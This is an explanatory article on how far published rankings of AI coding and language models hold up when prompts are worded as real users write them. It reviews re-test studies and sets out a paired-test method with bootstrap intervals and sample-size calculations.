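A more recent study ranked coding models by replaying recorded sessions with real programmers. Kim, Wu and Kim (2026), in *SWE-WhatIf*, built a simulated user from each recording, with a list of what the programmer had wanted and what had prompted each objection. The simulated user can therefore respond to an agent that takes a different path, for example by objecting to an early commit only if the new agent makes one. The score is the share of the programmer's goals that the agent met, adjusted for effort:

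adjusted score = share of goals met × (messages in the real session + 1) / (messages in the replay + 1)

Both message counts leave out the opening request. Five models each attempted 58 tasks once. The researchers ranked the models separately on tasks with detailed opening requests and tasks with brief ones.

| Model | Rank, detailed openings (26 tasks) | Rank, brief openings (32 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
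| GPT-6 Sol | 1 | 3 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 2 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 3 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 4 | 2 |
| Kimi K3 | 5 | 5 |

Four of the ten pairs change order, which gives a tau of only 0.2. Both GPT models rank above both Claude models after a detailed opening and below them after a brief one. With detailed openings, the models met similar numbers of goals, but the GPT models needed fewer messages. With brief openings, the Claude models met more goals.

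The two columns come from different tasks, so the apparent strong interaction between model and wording may have other causes. Programmers may write brief openings for particular kinds of work, and results from one run on 26 or 32 tasks could vary considerably by chance. In RealSWE, a different group, Kim and colleagues, gave models the same tasks in both wordings, and only two of 21 pairs of models changed order. That experiment allowed no follow-up messages, so it couldn't detect a difference in how well models handle requirements that arrive later.

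### Rankings that survive large falls in scores

The evidence for trusting rankings comes largely from older work on image recognition and question answering. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built new test sets for two image benchmarks, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, by repeating the original procedures as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet, but the order of the models hardly changed.

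For CIFAR-10, a straight line described the relation between the old and new scores:

new accuracy = 1.69 × old accuracy − 72.7

By this formula, a model that scores 97% on the old test scores 91.2% on the new one, a loss of 5.8 points. A model that scores 90% on the old test drops to 79.4%, a loss of 10.6 points. Because the better model loses less, its lead grows from 7 points to almost 12.

Models with close scores changed places. On the new ImageNet test, the model that had been first dropped to third, and the one that had been fourth rose to first. They had scored 82.9% and 82.5% on the old test, and both scored 72.2% on the new one.

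Miller, Krauth and colleagues (2020), in *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models*, found much the same for more than 100 models from the SQuAD leaderboard. They wrote new questions about Wikipedia articles, New York Times articles, Reddit posts and Amazon reviews. They measured F1, the word overlap between a model's answer and the reference answer. Scores stayed close to the originals on the new Wikipedia passages but fell by an average of 3.8 points on the newspaper articles, 14.0 on Reddit and 17.4 on Amazon. Human scores fell by no more than about 3 points on any of these last three sets. Still, a model's old score predicted its new one well, with a straight line explaining 89% of the variation between models on Amazon and more on the other sets.

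The exception was the top model, XLNet. Its 0.2-point lead on SQuAD over a variant with nearly the same design did not carry over to Amazon, where XLNet lost 13.4 points and the variant lost 9.2. XLNet fell to fifth place and the variant stayed second.

Neither study varied how users word their requests. Crowdworkers wrote all of Miller and colleagues' questions with the passage in view, under nearly the same instructions as for SQuAD, so the questions still came from people who knew the answers. Most of the models were also similar, since their developers had built them for SQuAD. A neural network and BM25 swapped ranks when they were tested on real searches from Natural Questions instead of SQuAD's questions.

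### What newer comparisons have found

Later studies of language models mostly find that rankings are stable overall but unreliable for models with similar scores. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) paraphrased benchmark questions and found significantly lower scores but relatively stable rankings. *MÖVE* (2026), a German benchmark for public administration, compared 15 models on summaries of legal texts under three versions of the prompt. The average tau was 0.68, so about one pair of models in six changed order. Most changes were in the middle of the ranking, where scores were close, while the best and worst groups stayed apart. More specific prompts raised every model's scores.

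*Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?* (2026) shows that tau can be high even when the order of models with close scores is unreliable. It kept only part of each of five benchmarks, using questions selected in a way that could expose differences between model families. With half the questions, tau was at least 0.90 on every benchmark, but 31% to 47% of the pairs of models from different developers that had been within one point of each other switched order.

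Rankings agree much less when the task changes than when only the questions change. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) compared rankings on tests of common sense with rankings on practical tasks that should require it, and models typically moved six or seven places. *AgentLens* (2026) ranked 11 coding models by reviewing their work in production settings. Its ranking agreed with benchmarks that have models carry out multi-step tasks with tools, but not with tests of reasoning or of following instructions. A buyer should therefore look for a benchmark with the right kind of task before considering its wording.

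### Testing a comparison on real requests

A company that wants to know whether a published ranking holds for its own users could run a paired test in six steps.

1. Collect real requests and leave them as people typed them. Kucia and Gawlik recommend 50 to 100 before launching a search system. Microsoft's *Build a prompt set and assertions for an eval*, part of the guidance for its Fluent design system, suggests taking them from research sessions, support tickets and usage logs.
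2. Write a benchmark-style version of each request. The writer should ask the person who made the request what they wanted, because otherwise the detailed version will contain guesses. Both versions need the same tests or checklist.
3. Run every system on both versions, preferably several times.
4. For each task, calculate how much system A's lead over system B shrinks when the wording changes.
5. Resample the tasks to find out how uncertain the average shift is.
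6. Compare the two rankings, and report an interval for their agreement.

A trivial system is worth including in the third step because, like the fixed list of five pages in Warsaw, it shows how much of a score requires no skill. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, found that an agent that did nothing succeeded on 38% of the airline tasks in τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents, while an agent running GPT-4o succeeded on 35%.

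For task i, the quantity in the fourth step is:

x(i) = [Y(A, benchmark) − Y(B, benchmark)] − [Y(A, user) − Y(B, user)]

Y is 1 if the system completes the task and 0 if it fails. If the system is run several times, Y is the average of those results. The average of x(i) estimates the difference between the two systems' losses, and the evaluator can compare this difference with A's lead on the benchmark.

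To resample, the evaluator draws tasks at random from the original set, with replacement, until there are as many as before, so some tasks may appear more than once and others not at all. The evaluator recalculates the average shift, repeats the process several thousand times, and takes the range that contains the middle 95% of results. All the runs and wordings of a task have to stay together, because they aren't independent. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) also resamples whole questions rather than single paraphrases.

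### How many requests are enough

If s is the standard deviation of x(i) and n is the number of tasks, the 95% interval for the average shift is approximately:

average shift ± 1.96 × s / √n

With one run per version, x(i) can be any whole number from −2 to 2. Suppose it is 0 for 70% of tasks, 1 or −1 for 28%, and 2 or −2 for 2%, with positive and negative values about equally common. Then s is 0.6. With RealSWE's 381 tasks, the interval is ±1.96 × 0.6 / √381, or about ±6 percentage points.

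Repeated runs average out chance. RealSWE used three runs, and the interval around its 3.7-point shift extended about 3.3 points on each side, which implies an s of roughly 0.33. The table shows the interval width for both values of s.

| Number of tasks | One run (s = 0.6) | RealSWE's precision (s = 0.33) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | ±16.6 points | ±9.1 points |
| 100 | ±11.8 points | ±6.5 points |
| 381 | ±6.0 points | ±3.3 points |
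| 1,500 | ±3.0 points | ±1.7 points |

A set of 50 to 100 requests can therefore reveal a large interaction, but can't show that there is none. An interval of ±6 points is enough to confirm a 15-point lead if the estimated shift is small. It is too wide to rank the four RealSWE models that were within two points of one another on the original wording. The estimate is also more precise if the two systems tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks, because x(i) then varies less.

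A buyer who only wants to choose between the tested systems can compare them on the real requests, without the benchmark-style versions. The paired test is for people who want to know whether they can trust the benchmark for later decisions, such as whether to switch when a new model tops the ranking.

An evaluator who tests many pairs will find some apparent reversals by chance. With 21 pairs, as in RealSWE, about one would seem to shift at the 5% level even if wording affected all the systems equally. *evalci* (2026), a free program for comparing models, tests every pair and corrects for the number of tests. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) provides formulas for paired comparisons and for calculating in advance how many questions an evaluation needs.

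Rank correlations also need an interval. *RehearsalBench* (2026), which tests how well models predict the results of changes in companies, compared how 12 models ranked on its benchmark with how they ranked on real changes. The rank correlation was 0.92, but the interval from resampling ran from 0.50 to 0.92. The estimate is at the top of the interval because resampling adds noise, which usually makes two rankings agree less.

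A low tau may reflect variation between runs rather than a difference in wording. If two separate sets of runs on the benchmark wording agree with a tau of only 0.85, a tau of 0.81 between benchmark and user wording is weak evidence that wording affects the ranking. Comparing rankings requires this same-wording baseline, as testing for convergence does.

### Does a rewording count as a new test?

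Evaluators disagree about whether to test more tasks or more wordings of each task. Microsoft advises designers to vary the context rather than the phrasing, and counts three rewordings of a request as one prompt. Mizrahi and colleagues call for testing models on a large collection of paraphrases. Research on search engines gives some support to testing more wordings. *Generative Information Retrieval Evaluation* (2024) describes studies in which people who wanted the same information wrote more than 50 different queries. It also describes a study in which the choice of query affected results more than the choice of topic or search method did.

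The two positions are answers to different questions. Suppose an evaluator compares two systems on n tasks with k wordings each. Let the difference between the systems vary from task to task with a standard deviation of t, and from one wording of a task to another with a standard deviation of v. The standard error of the average difference is:

√(t² / n + v² / (n × k))

Extra wordings reduce only the second term. If t is 0.5 and v is 0.3 (invented figures), 100 tasks with one wording each give a standard error of 5.8 points. Ten wordings of each task reduce it to 5.1 points, while 1,000 different tasks with one wording each reduce it to 1.8. Treating the 1,000 rewordings as independent tasks would also give 1.8 points, but would overstate the precision by a factor of almost three. Microsoft is right that rewordings add little to an estimate of which system is better across many tasks.

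With only one wording per task, however, an evaluator can't tell whether the task or the wording caused a system to fail. Estimating v, or the interaction between system and wording, requires at least two wordings of the same task. Microsoft's guidance allows for this because it also calls for three to five differently worded prompts in each scenario, though it doesn't count them as additional scenarios.

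It also treats a prompt with missing inputs as a new scenario rather than a rewording. By this rule, "The loader crashes" and "loader's broken, fix it" are the same scenario, but a bug report that leaves out the desired behaviour is a different scenario.

The choice of wordings matters more than their number. Twenty paraphrases by a language model might all be complete, well-formed sentences, and averaging over them would give a precise estimate for a kind of request that few users send. Two wordings per task are enough to check whether a benchmark's ranking holds for users, if one comes from a user and the other resembles the benchmark. With two systems and 1,200 runs, an evaluator could test 300 tasks in both wordings and estimate the shift to within about 7 points. Using the same number of runs to test 20 wordings of 30 tasks would reveal a lot about those tasks, but the result could easily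 change with a different 30.
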